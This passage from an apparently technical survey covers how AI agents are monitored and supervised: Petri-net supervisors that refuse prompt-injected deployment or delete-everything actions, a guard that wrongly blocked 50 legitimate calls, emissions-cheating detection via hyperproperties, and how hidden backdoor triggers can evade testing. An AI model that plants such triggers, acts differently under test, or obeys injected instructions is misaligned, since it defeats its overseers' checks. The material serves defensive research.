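The fault was in the release process, so even a perfectly obedient agent would have had this problem. All five versions also let the supervisor refuse a human's approval, which is unrealistic. Making human decisions uncontrollable strengthens the negative result for the one-step rollout, and the two-step version works either way.

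The solution assumes that *publish* takes effect at once. If it takes ten minutes to reach all the servers, an incident can again occur before it finishes, so the company would need a faster switch or another step that it can refuse.

### What a refusal costs

In classical supervisory control, a refused event doesn't happen, but a language model may propose it again, and each attempt requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu show that the maximally permissive supervisor can therefore require far more calls than a stricter one.

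Their example has a start, a room and a goal. From the start, the agent can go directly to the goal or enter the room. From the room, it can exit to the goal or cause a forbidden fault. The room could be an administrator's console, where the agent can make an ordinary change or delete everything. Entering is safe because the supervisor can refuse the fault, so the maximally permissive supervisor allows the agent to enter. A stricter supervisor refuses entry.

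Let *a* be the probability that the agent proposes entering when it is at the start, and *b* the probability that it proposes the fault when it is in the room. The expected numbers of model calls are

- maximally permissive: 1 + *a* / (1 − *b*),
- stricter: 1 / (1 − *a*).

If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.99, the maximally permissive supervisor needs 51 calls on average and the stricter one needs 2. The first average grows without limit as *b* approaches 1, which could happen if an injected instruction keeps telling the agent to delete everything.

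A company would probably cap the number of calls, but tasks would then fail instead. With a cap of 20 and the same probabilities, the agent would not finish about 41% of runs under the maximally permissive supervisor and about one in a million under the stricter one.

Gu and Zhu therefore compute a supervisor that minimises the expected cost. Let *J*(*M*) be the lowest expected cost of finishing from marking *M*, and let *c* be the cost of an admitted call, which is 1 if all calls count and 0 if only refusals do. The new supervisor refuses a safe action that leads from *M* to *M*′ if

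*c* + *J*(*M*′) > 1 + *J*(*M*),

that is, if admitting the action costs more on average than refusing it. The calculation needs an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action. A wrong estimate can't make the supervisor unsafe, because it only removes actions from those that the maximally permissive supervisor allows. But it can be expensive. If the true values are *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.01 and the company estimates 0.5 and 0.99, it will choose the stricter supervisor and need 100 calls on average instead of 2.

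The release agent's choice is whether to run the tests or the security scan first. Gu and Zhu suppose that while both are pending, the agent proposes each with probability 0.425 and something useless otherwise. Once the scan is done, it proposes the tests with probability 0.85. But if it has run the tests and not the scan, it asks to start the rollout prematurely with probability *h* and proposes the scan with probability 1 − *h*.

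Suppose the agent proposes the tests first. If the harness admits them, the agent needs another 1/(1 − *h*) proposals on average to get to the scan. If the harness refuses, the agent needs 1/0.425 proposals to get to the scan and then 1/0.85 to get to the tests, or 60/17 ≈ 3.5 in total. Refusing is cheaper if

1/(1 − *h*) > 60/17, which means *h* > 43/60 ≈ 0.72.

Above this threshold, the supervisor requires the scan to happen first, which takes only one more monitor place. At *h* = 0.98, premature requests add about 24 refusals per run under the maximally permissive supervisor and about 1.2 under the new one.

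The figure of 43/60 depends on the assumed probabilities and is not a general recommendation. The saving also requires premature requests to come mainly after the tests. Changing the order saves nothing if they are equally likely after either check, which may well be the case for an agent influenced by "deploy immediately".

The cost model assumes that an agent learns nothing from a refusal and chooses again with the same probabilities. Experiments with real models suggest that what the agent learns matters a lot. Anand and colleagues describe a run in which another system, DynaGuard, blocked 50 consecutive calls by the model Gemma 4. DynaGuard had wrongly decided that the agent needed a user's confirmation, and the agent kept cycling through the same few calls until it reached its limit. AgentSpec blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative,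 and 5 runs ended with no flight.

MENTOR suggests a permitted call whenever it blocks one. Anand and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it correctly in all five attempts. With MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose from 62% to 77% on a set of office tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, and its rise from 23% to 26% on the retail tasks is within the margin of error. Xu and colleagues also found that feedback helped. In 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 without feedback, 37 with structured error messages and 55 when they used the reason for the refusal to make a new plan.

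However, Gu and Zhu's calculation requires the harness to hide which actions the supervisor permits, because an agent that knew them would propose different actions. They also warn that an attacker can use refusals, through an injected instruction, to probe for protected information. A company may have to choose between explaining refusals, which seems to help agents finish their tasks, and keeping the calculation valid, though the safety theorem holds either way.

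### Tests and limits

Gu and Zhu's experiment used a script rather than a language model or a deployed system. The script usually proposed the correct next step but sometimes acted two steps early. An injected instruction made it propose the rollout immediately, with a probability of up to 50%. They simulated 10,000 runs at each injection rate with no protection, with a classifier that missed 10% or 30% of injected requests, and with the Petri net.

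Without any injection, about 15% of runs ended in an unauthorised deployment, whether they had no protection or used the classifier. With the net, no runs did at any injection rate, and the script finished every task. Besides refusing injections, the net refused about 1.5 early proposals per run.

As with C-Trace, the zero holds by construction, because the rollout can't start while *Approved* is empty. The comparison also disadvantages the classifier, which is designed never to block a premature deployment that the script proposes by itself. A simple check for an unspent approval would have scored zero too. No incidents occurred in the simulation, so it did not test the supervisor's ability to look ahead, and only the proof supports that ability. Anand and colleagues, by contrast, tested MENTOR on real models, but they acknowledge that their method does not prove that the formal rules capture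 the manual correctly.

Gu and Zhu are clear that their guarantee concerns which actions happen, in what order and how often. It does not cover

- malicious content in a permitted call, such as a patch with a hidden backdoor;
- leaks through permitted actions, such as a secret in the text of an allowed message;
- a human who approves something malicious by mistake.

The validator is supposed to catch bad arguments, but Gu and Zhu do not analyse how well it could. An injected request that passes all four checks goes through. Matching hashes ensure that the agent deploys exactly the software the reviewer approved, including any backdoor the reviewer missed.

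## Emissions tests and norms that compare several runs

The Petri net harness checks each action against what has happened so far in the current run, so it cannot check norms about how behaviour in one situation relates to behaviour in another. Cheating in diesel emissions tests is the best-known example of breaking such a norm. In autumn 2015 it emerged that millions of diesel cars contained software that cleaned the exhaust properly during the official test but much less well on the road. Software could easily recognise the European Union's test because the car always followed the same speed profile, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets it drive without moving.

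Car software need not be learned, but as with a learned agent, an inspector usually cannot examine its internals, because manufacturers keep them secret. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that outsiders can therefore detect the cheating only by observing what the product does.

### Close inputs, close outputs

*Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) calls software "doped" if the manufacturer has hidden a function in it that works against the user or society. The paper's formal definitions leave out intent because it is hard to establish from behaviour. For example, an iPhone update once disabled phones with unauthorised repairs, which looked deliberate but turned out to be a glitch.

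The definitions rely on a *contract*, which lists the standard inputs (here, the official test) and says how to measure the distance between two inputs and between two outputs. It also sets two thresholds, κ<sub>i</sub> for inputs and κ<sub>o</sub> for outputs. A program *P* that always gives the same output for the same input is *robustly clean* if, for every standard input *i* and every input *i*′,

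if distance(*i*, *i*′) ≤ κ<sub>i</sub>, then distance(*P*(*i*), *P*(*i*′)) ≤ κ<sub>o</sub>.

In words, inputs close to the official test must produce outputs close to the official result.

D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate this with a toy engine controller. The throttle can take any value up to 2, but the official test uses only values up to 1. The controller injects a fluid that reduces nitrogen oxides (NO<sub>x</sub>), and emissions are throttle³ / (2 × dose). An honest controller always sets the dose to throttle². A cheating one sets it to throttle² only in the test range and otherwise sets it to the throttle value, which is too little.

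| Throttle | NO<sub>x</sub>, honest | NO<sub>x</sub>, cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (test range) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 (test range) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The official test cannot distinguish these controllers, but the definition can when κ<sub>i</sub> = 2 and κ<sub>o</sub> = 1. The honest controller's outputs never differ by more than 1, but the cheating controller's outputs at 1 and 2 differ by 1.5.

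A fixed threshold can miss cheating. At throttle values of 1 and 1.5, the cheating controller's outputs differ by 0.625, which is within the threshold κ<sub>o</sub>. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore also define a version in which the permitted output difference is a function *f* of the input distance. With *f*(*x*) = *x*/2, the permitted difference for this pair is 0.25, so the pair reveals the cheating.

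For a drive that lasts many minutes, the definition with two thresholds compares outputs only as long as the inputs have stayed close at every moment so far. Once the driver strays too far from the standard cycle, the definition places no limit on the car's emissions for the rest of the run, even if the driver returns to the cycle. This allows software to legitimately protect the engine in unusual conditions, but a driver's mistake can also keep excessive emissions from counting as a violation.

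### Tests on rollers

Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space*, tested a three-year-old Nissan NV200 diesel on a chassis dynamometer. Their contract allowed speed to deviate by 15 km/h and NO<sub>x</sub> by 180 mg/km. They drove the standard cycle twice and measured an average of 182 mg/km, although the legal limit was 80 and the car's documents gave 60.8. They then drove three variants, each twice:

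- *Reordered*: the same cycle with some of its urban phases in a different order.
- *Double*: two standard cycles in a row.
- *Wavy*: the standard cycle with a small regular wave of up to 5 km/h added to the speed.

| Run | NO<sub>x</sub> (mg/km) | Above standard result | Largest speed deviation (km/h) | Verdict with exact timing | Verdict with time tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered 1 | 392 | 210 | 16 | excused | violated |
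| Reordered 2 | 316 | 134 | 11 | satisfied | satisfied |
| Double 1, second half | 382 | 200 | 15 | violated | violated |
| Double 2, second half | 408 | 226 | 25 | excused | violated |
| Wavy 1 | 483 | 301 | 18 | excused | violated |
| Wavy 2 | 632 | 450 | 13 | violated | violated |

"Excused" means that the driver deviated by more than 15 km/h, so the car passed automatically. A driver who brakes two seconds late can easily deviate that much for a moment, so Biewer and colleagues extended the definition to allow small shifts in time. With a tolerance of two seconds (three for the first reordered run), none of the six runs is excused, and five violate the contract.

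The double cycle is the most suspicious. Many exhaust-cleaning systems work well only when the engine is hot, so the second half should have been cleaner than the first, but it emitted 1.7 times as much in one run and twice as much in the other. Biewer and colleagues find no physical explanation and note that software could detect the end of the test by counting its 1,180 seconds. The wavy cycle involves more acceleration, which could explain part of the increase, but they consider emissions of 2.7 and 3.5 times the standard result too high for a trustworthy system.

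There are only a few runs, and their results vary. The two wavy runs differ by 149 mg/km, and the cleaning system has internal phases that an outside observer cannot predict. One reordered run exceeded the limit by 30 mg/km and the other stayed 46 mg/km below it, so chance may explain why only one exceeded it. The 450 mg/km is much harder to explain by chance.

The contract also allows higher emissions from a car that does badly in the standard test. This car could emit up to 182 + 180 = 362 mg/km, over four times the legal limit, and still count as clean. A car that pollutes equally on every run is also robustly clean, however much it emits. Regulators therefore need an absolute limit as well as a comparison between runs.

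### Searching for a revealing test

Experts designed these variants by hand. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) used a program to search for revealing ones. They recorded speed, acceleration and NO<sub>x</sub> every second during drives on public roads with two Audi A6 diesels. They predicted emissions for a new speed profile by averaging the NO<sub>x</sub> values recorded at similar speeds and accelerations. The program tried up to 3,000 profiles within 15 km/h of the standard cycle, looking for the largest predicted deviation.

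| Car | Predicted NO<sub>x</sub>, standard cycle | Permitted deviation | Predicted NO<sub>x</sub>, worst profile found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 model | 86 | 88 | 182 |
| 2021 model | 9 | 40 | 11 |

The 2020 model exceeds its permitted deviation by 8 mg/km. The paper gives both 84 and 86 mg/km for this model's standard cycle, but only 86 fits the reported excess. For the 2021 model, a hundred searches found no violation.

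Nobody has driven the generated profiles with the real cars, so the violations are predicted, not measured. The method predicts emissions only from the current speed and acceleration, so it can't represent a car that stops cleaning its exhaust after 1,180 seconds, as the Nissan seemed to do in the double cycle.

### Why one trace is not enough

In all these tests, the evidence comes from comparing runs. The trace of the second wavy run records 632 mg/km, but not what the same car emits in the standard test.

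*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory. A *trace property* is a set of permitted traces, and a system complies if each of its traces is in the set. All the temporal-logic norms discussed so far are trace properties. A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted sets of traces, and a system complies if the set of all its traces is one of the permitted sets.

Three imaginary cars show that no trace property can express robust cleanness. The contract again permits a difference of 180 mg/km.

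| Car | Standard cycle | Wavy cycle | Robustly clean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 182 | 190 | yes |
| B | 500 | 632 | yes |
| C | 182 | 632 | no |

Suppose some set of permitted traces admitted exactly the clean cars. It would have to contain every trace of A and B. But each trace of C is also a trace of A or B, so the set would admit C as well.

A common confidentiality norm also compares runs. It requires that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs are. If a shop's agent offers a customer a 10% discount, the conversation alone doesn't show whether the offer depended on another customer's private data. An observer would have to compare that run with one in which only that data was different.

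Whether a norm compares several runs depends on what counts as a run. The glass-box norm that similar mortgage customers get the same decision compares runs if each application is a separate trace. If the bank's whole log is one trace, an ordinary monitor with enough memory can check the norm, but only for people who applied. This would not work for a car's daily log, because ordinary drivers never drive the standard cycle.

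Clarkson and Schneider also extend the distinction between safety and liveness to hyperproperties, and prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. D'Argenio and colleagues observe that robust cleanness is a safety hyperproperty.

Such norms can be written in HyperLTL, an extension of linear temporal logic whose formulas begin with "for every trace" or "there is a trace". If the program's code is available, a model checker can check all pairs of runs. D'Argenio and colleagues used one called MCHyper to prove that the honest controller is robustly clean. If a car's software is secret, testers can only drive the car and compare the runs they record.

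### When outside observation cannot settle the matter

Two runs are enough to refute a norm that must hold for every pair of runs. But the Nissan's emissions varied when the testers repeated a cycle, and such systems need a more complicated definition. Every result from a cycle near the official test must be close to *some* result that the car could produce in the official test, and the reverse must also hold.

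The manufacturer can then answer the 632 mg/km result by claiming that the standard cycle also sometimes produces 600 mg/km, and that the testers didn't repeat it often enough. No finite number of repetitions can rule this out. The testers can't confirm compliance either, because there is always another cycle to try. The verdict therefore stays "inconclusive".

According to *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019), many norms of the form "for every run there is another run such that …" cannot be monitored on a black box. A contract can avoid this problem by including a finite list of reference runs and their outputs. Biewer, Baum and colleagues prove that a formula about a single trace is then enough, because one can attach the reference runs to each new run. The average of 182 mg/km served the same purpose in the Nissan tests. The manufacturer can still dispute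 whether the list is complete, but must do so before the test.

The other way is to use a model of the system, which makes the system a grey box. The 2019 paper does this for *distributed data minimality*. This norm applies when several parties each supply part of the data, and it roughly forbids collecting details that can never affect the result. Suppose a benefits program receives a person's exact age from one office and their income from another, but checks only whether the person is at least 18. Ages 30 and 40 then lead to the same decision at every income, so the program collects more detail than it needs.

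An outside observer who has tried a thousand incomes cannot prove that the two ages always give the same result, because the results might differ at the next income. The grey-box monitor starts from the program's *symbolic execution tree*, which lists every path through the program and the conditions for taking it. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can be true together, to check whether any income could lead to different results for the two ages. If none can, the monitor can report a violation.

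This has limits even when the code is available. The monitor is a program, and no program can decide every question about other programs, so the paper includes computability in its definition of what can be monitored. For a language-model agent available only through its inputs and outputs, there is no such tree, so someone would first have to obtain a model of the agent another way and show that it is accurate.

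### Fairness to one person

Biewer, Baum and colleagues apply the same definition to decisions about people. In their example, a hypothetical university scores applicants to a doctoral programme by the rank of their last institution, their grades and a test result. An employee rejects everyone below a certain score unless she finds a problem with the scoring. Checking every case by hand would be tedious and error-prone.

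*Individual fairness* means treating similar people similarly. A well-known version by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues limits the difference between two people's results to a constant multiple of the difference between the people. Biewer, Baum and colleagues replace the constant multiple with the function *f* from the emissions example:

distance(*P*(*i*), *P*(*i*′)) ≤ *f*(distance(*i*, *i*′)).

Here *i* is the actual applicant and *i*′ is any other person, real or hypothetical. After each decision, the monitor generates applicants similar to the real one, runs the scoring program on them and checks for unfair differences.

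Suppose an applicant with a grade average of 3.6 gets 55 points, and the university's minimum is 60. The contract allows scores to differ by at most 2 points for each 0.1 difference in grade average. The monitor runs the program on an otherwise identical applicant with an average of 3.5, and this weaker applicant gets 70 points. The scores differ by 15 points when the contract allows at most 2, so the employee has good reason to review the case before rejecting the first applicant.

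The bank in the glass-box example could compare only real customers. Inventing applicants avoids this restriction but requires permission to run the system on any input. The system must also not recognise the invented cases and treat them differently, as the cheating cars did with the official test.

It also requires a sensible measure of how similar two people are. This is much harder than subtracting speeds, and researchers are still working on it. Biewer, Baum and colleagues do not want the monitor to decide by itself, because there may be a good reason to treat two similar people differently. The monitor addresses only unfairness that the scoring program introduces. If the test itself is harder for some applicants for reasons unrelated to ability, their low results enter the program as ordinary data. A program that gives everyone 50 points, regardless of ability, also satisfies the formula.

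### Fairness between groups

*Group fairness* compares rates, such as the share of applicants in each of two groups who get a loan. Suppose a norm allows these shares to differ by at most 10 percentage points. No single decision or pair of decisions can violate this norm, so the monitor has to estimate probabilities from many decisions.

Thomas Henzinger and colleagues have developed monitors that do this from one long run of an opaque system. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), which continues this work, notes that automata-based monitors, like those for temporal logic, cannot perform such statistical checks. It assumes that the system behaves like a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. The monitor does not need to know these probabilities to estimate the fairness of the run with a statistical error bound.

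A simple calculation shows how much data this can take. If a group has *n* applicants whose decisions are independent of each other, Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed share differs from the true probability by more than

√( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

with a probability of at most δ. For 95% confidence about both groups together, set δ = 0.025 for each. Suppose the bank accepts 62% of one group and 56% of the other.

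| Applicants per group | Margin per group | True difference lies between | Verdict on "at most 10 points" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | −3.4 and 15.4 points | inconclusive |
| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 3.0 and 9.0 points | satisfied |

In temporal logic, a verdict of "satisfied" is certain and permanent, but here it has up to a 5% chance of resting on a wrong confidence interval. If the monitor reports after every decision, the chance that at least one interval is wrong grows. The group's first monitors were only "pointwise sound", which means that the confidence level applies to each report separately. Statisticians have also developed *confidence sequences*, which *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites and whose confidence level covers all reports together. They are the better choice if a single alarm has serious consequences.

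The estimate also depends on the probabilities staying the same. If the bank retrains its model halfway through, the monitor averages two different policies and can miss a recent bias that follows years of fair decisions. Applicants may also change, for instance by learning what the bank rewards and adapting. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* leaves such changing populations to separate work by the same group, which has also built tools that alter decisions to enforce fairness. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) covers monitors that receive only partial information about the system's state.

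### What a Petri net would need

A standard Petri net has one marking at a time and produces one run at a time, so a "violated" place can record that a car emitted 632 mg/km, but not that the same car would have emitted 182 mg/km in the official test.

D'Argenio and colleagues handle this problem for ordinary programs with *self-composition*, in which they run the program, run a copy with renamed variables, and compare the results. The same idea should work for nets. A designer could draw two copies of the net and add a token that makes them take turns, to keep them in step. The tokens would need colours to carry speeds and emissions. Another transition would put a token in "violated" if the inputs have stayed close and the outputs are too far apart. An ordinary search for reachable markings could then check the norm.

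Using two copies makes the search larger. If one copy has *m* reachable markings, two copies can have up to *m*², before counting the extra places. Gu and Zhu's two-step release process has 32 markings, which gives up to 1,024 for two copies.

Norms of the form "for every run there is another run" need more than a search of the doubled net. That search can show whether some pair of runs differs, but a violation of these norms is a run that *no* other run matches. Finding one would require tracking the set of markings the second copy could be in while still matching the first. With 32 markings, there are 2<sup>32</sup>, or about four billion, possible sets. Group fairness needs a different extension, in which transitions have probabilities.

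A net that admits or refuses decisions could enforce the bank's similar-customers norm without a second copy. It would keep a coloured token for each past decision and refuse any new decision that conflicts with an earlier one. But each application would add a token, so the number of reachable markings would have no limit, and Gu and Zhu's method of searching all of them in advance would no longer work.

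## Learning a model of the agent from its behaviour

A grey-box monitor needs a model of the system. Nobody can write one directly for an agent whose internals are withheld or unreadable, but it may be possible to learn one. Testers give the agent many inputs, build a simpler *surrogate model* that responds in the same way, and run a model checker on it instead of on the agent. The resulting proof covers every run of the surrogate, including runs that nobody has tried on the agent. Whether the proof also covers the agent depends on how closely the surrogate matches the agent's behaviour.

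### Angluin's algorithm on a machine with three states

The standard method is the L∗ algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It requires the system's responses to chosen sequences of inputs and a way to check whether a proposed model is correct. If the model is wrong, the check must also provide a sequence on which the model and the system differ.

Suppose a small deployment agent can receive two inputs about a release: *a* (a reviewer approves it) and *r* (a reviewer rejects it). After each sequence of inputs, testers note whether the agent is ready to deploy (1) or not (0). The agent is ready whenever the last two inputs were approvals, but the testers do not know this rule. The agent therefore has three states, for zero, one, and two or more approvals since the last rejection.

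The algorithm fills in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a sequence of inputs, each column for a continuation, and the entry gives the agent's response after both. Sequences with identical rows provisionally count as the same state. As *Learning a DFA* explains, the table must meet two conditions before it defines a model:

- It is *closed* if one more input after any sequence on the list of states leads to a row that is already on that list.
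- It is *consistent* if two sequences with identical rows still have identical rows after the same further input.

The steps, which *Learning Automata* (2024) sets out as a program, go as follows here.

1. The list of states starts with the empty sequence. The agent is not ready at the start, after *a* or after *r*. All rows are 0, so the first model has one state and never deploys.
2. This model is wrong, because the agent is ready after *aa*. The algorithm adds *a* and *aa* to the list of states.
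3. The empty sequence and *a* both have the entry 0. After another *a*, however, one gives 0 and the other gives 1. The table is inconsistent, so the algorithm adds a column for "followed by *a*" to tell them apart.

| Sequence | Ready now | Ready after another *a* | Approvals since last rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | none |
| *a* | 0 | 1 | one |
| *aa* | 1 | 1 | two or more |
| *r* | 0 | 0 | none |
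| *ar* | 0 | 0 | none |
| *aaa* | 1 | 1 | two or more |
| *aar* | 0 | 0 | none |

The table now has three different rows, which become the model's three states. The last four rows complete the transitions between them. For example, *aar* has the same row as the empty sequence, so a rejection after two approvals leads back to the start. The model is now correct, and filling in the table took only 11 different sequences.

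Step 2 is the difficult step because someone had to know that the first model was wrong. Angluin's algorithm relies on a "teacher" who knows the system, but an agent with inaccessible internals has no such teacher.

### Black-box checking

*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) replaces the teacher with tests and adds a model checker. The method alternates among four steps.

1. The learning algorithm proposes a model.
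2. The model checker searches the model for a run that violates the norm.
3. If there is one, testers try it on the real system. If the system carries it out, the violation is real. Otherwise the model is wrong, and the algorithm uses the run to improve it.
4. If there is none, testers compare the model with the system on many other sequences. Any difference improves the model.

Suppose the norm is that the agent must never deploy a release that a reviewer has rejected. The first model never deploys, so the model checker finds no violation, and the comparison in step 4 finds a difference on *aa*. In the three-state model, the model checker finds the sequence *raa*, where two approvals after a rejection make the agent ready to deploy. Testers try *raa* on the agent and confirm that it is ready to deploy. This sequence was not among the 11 in the table, so the model led them to a violation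 they had not observed.

Vaandrager, in *Model Learning*, describes the model checker as a preprocessor for the tests, since it can reject a model before the comparison in step 4. However, *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that most applications, such as finding bugs in network protocols, run the model checker only at the end, when the tests no longer find differences.

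Black-box checking can establish compliance if it finds no violation, but only under certain assumptions. Peled and colleagues assume that the testers know all possible inputs and an upper limit *n* on the number of states, that they can always reset the system, and that it is deterministic, so the same inputs always lead to the same state. A test that Vasilevskii published in 1973 and Chow in 1978 is then complete, meaning that a system that passes it behaves exactly like the model.

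*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives the cost of this test as proportional to

*l*² · *n* · *p*<sup>*n* − *l* + 1</sup>,

where *l* is the number of states in the model and *p* the number of possible inputs. With three states in the model and ten inputs, the formula gives 270 if the system can have at most three states and 810 million if it can have nine. The six states that might exist, but that nobody has found, account for nearly all of the cost.

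If the number of states has a known limit, a finite test can also prove violations that no log of a running agent can prove. For example, an agent with at most nine states might be required to eventually delete the data. Testers send it the same reminder ten times, and it never deletes anything. It must have been in the same state before two of the reminders. Because it is deterministic, it would repeat the same loop forever if the reminders continued, which violates the norm. Without a known limit, Peled and colleagues note, *r* repetitions show only that the system either contains an error or has more than *r* states.

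### What a hidden trigger costs to find

The limit on the number of states is necessary. In 1956 Edward Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, a different machine would have given the same results. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* states that no algorithm can identify every machine of this kind if the number of states is unknown. *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* reports that E. Mark Gold showed a learner can still identify a finite automaton "in the limit", meaning that its guesses eventually become correct and stay correct, but the learner can't determine when this has happened.

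If the number of states has a known limit, a machine can be identified from its behaviour, but this can take a very large number of tests. Peled and colleagues use the fact that a machine with at most *n* states is determined by its responses to all sequences of 2*n* − 1 inputs. There are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 such sequences for three states and two possible inputs, and 10<sup>17</sup> for nine states and ten possible inputs.

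Checking a norm can be almost as hard as identifying the whole machine, as a *combination lock* shows. Suppose a deployment agent accepts ten inputs. It behaves properly until it receives one particular sequence of eight, and then deploys without approval. Any wrong input sends it back to the start. The agent has only nine states, but the trigger could be any of 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million, sequences.

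No test of fewer than 100 million inputs can rule out an eight-step trigger, however well it is designed. Such a test contains fewer than 100 million stretches of eight consecutive inputs, so it misses at least one eight-step sequence. An agent with exactly that trigger would give the same responses as an agent without one. At one input per second, 100 million inputs take over three years, and trying each sequence from a fresh start takes about 25 years.

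Yannakakis states in *Testing, Optimization, and Games* the general rule that each extra hidden state multiplies the length of the test by the number of inputs. For a language-model agent, the inputs are words. If testers choose from 10,000 words, there are 100 million possible two-word triggers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours are provably undetectable by any feasible amount of testing.

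Peled and colleagues call combination locks pathological and show that, for almost all randomly constructed machines, a test of moderate length will find an error if there is one. This is encouraging for accidental faults, but a planted trigger is not random. Even for a random machine, proving that there is no error still takes effort exponential in the number of states that might be hidden.

An upper bound on the number of states of a language-model agent would be enormous, because the agent's state includes everything it has read in the current conversation. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>40</sup> different ten-word texts. Peled and colleagues allow *n* to be an estimate of the size of only the part of the system that matters for the norm, which may be much smaller. But someone who cannot look inside the agent has little basis for such an estimate.

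### Agents that respond differently each time

Language-model agents also tend to break the assumption of determinism, since they often choose their words partly at random. If testers send *raa* once and the agent refuses to deploy, it may still deploy the next time. Yannakakis observes that if the system's choices are random and the testers can reset it, the probability of seeing the fault approaches 1 as they repeat the right inputs.

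*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) extends black-box checking to probabilistic systems. Its program, ProbBBC, learns a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the current state and the tester's input determine the probability of each next state. A model checker computes which choice of inputs makes an event, such as a crash, most likely. The program applies these inputs to the real system many times and compares the observed frequency with the prediction. If they differ too much, it searches for a run that explains the difference and uses it to improve the model.

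The researchers used 5,000 runs, so the observed frequency is within about 1.9 percentage points of the true probability at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

The researchers tested ProbBBC on eight benchmarks, including a message broker with 62 states, a network server with 156 and a slot machine with 471. The estimated probabilities were usually close to the true ones, and the program tended to find better inputs than an earlier method, especially when it could observe less of the system. They could check these results because they already had an exact model of each system. None of the systems was a learned agent, and none had more than 12 possible inputs.

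Shijubo and colleagues also prove that the learned model converges to the correct one with probability 1. The proof requires that the system has finitely many states, that its inputs and outputs together identify the current state, and that the tests keep sampling every relevant path. As with Gold's result, the proof gives testers no way to tell when the learned model has become correct.

### Predicting violations with a Markov chain

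*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies a learned model to an actual language-model agent to predict violations while the agent runs, not to prove that there are none. A Petri net with lookahead can also act before a violation, but its designers have to write down what may happen next, whereas ProbGuard estimates this from past runs.

In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The method has three steps.

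1. Experts choose a few yes-or-no statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state.
2. The program counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 cases, so this transition gets a probability of about 17%.
3. From these probabilities, the program computes how likely the robot is to stay safe from each state. If this falls below a threshold θ, it stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

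A smaller invented chain shows the calculation. When the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, it turns the stove off in half of all cases, which ends the danger, and otherwise leaves. Once it has left, at each step it returns with a probability of 70%, stays away with 20% and exceeds the time limit with 10%. Let *k* be the probability of an eventual violation from the kitchen and *w* the probability once it has left. Then

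*k* = 0.5*w* and *w* = 0.1 + 0.2*w* + 0.7*k*,

which gives *w* ≈ 0.22 and *k* ≈ 0.11. The robot's chance of staying safe is 89% in the kitchen and 78% outside it. With θ = 0.8, the monitor intervenes when the robot leaves. With θ = 0.9, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on.

The household tests used a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task to learn from. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

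| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Unsafe runs per 100 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 68 |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 60 |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 52 |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 26 |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 25 |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 29 |

Stopping the robot at the strictest threshold makes unsafe runs rare, largely because the robot gets so little done. Warnings look like the better compromise, because the robot completes over four times as many tasks with almost as few unsafe runs per completed task.

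ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules. In seven simulated scenarios, it warned of every traffic-rule violation and collision, up to 38.7 seconds ahead. But the earliest warnings came at θ = 0.7, where the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100%. At θ = 0.5, the rate was 75%. Only θ = 0.3 produced no false alarms, but at that setting the warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios. In one of those three, it came 0.01 seconds ahead, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to compute its answer.

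A theorem gives how many runs are enough for the computed probability of staying safe to be within 10 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence.

| | Runs needed | Runs used per task or scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 185 to 1,016 | 30 |
| Household robot | 530 to 100,000 | 30 |

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues say that they did not certify their models and wanted to find out whether a small number of runs is useful. A small number was enough to be useful in the household tests, but a company that needs the guarantee would have to collect far more data, and a margin of 10 points is wide for a threshold of 0.9.

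The guarantee also holds only if the next state depends on the current one alone. If the robot forgets the stove more often after a phone call, and no statement records phone calls, the chain averages over runs with and without them. More data will not correct this, because the model still has no record of the calls. C-Trace had the same problem when its extractor missed a date of birth.

### What 3,000 clean runs establish

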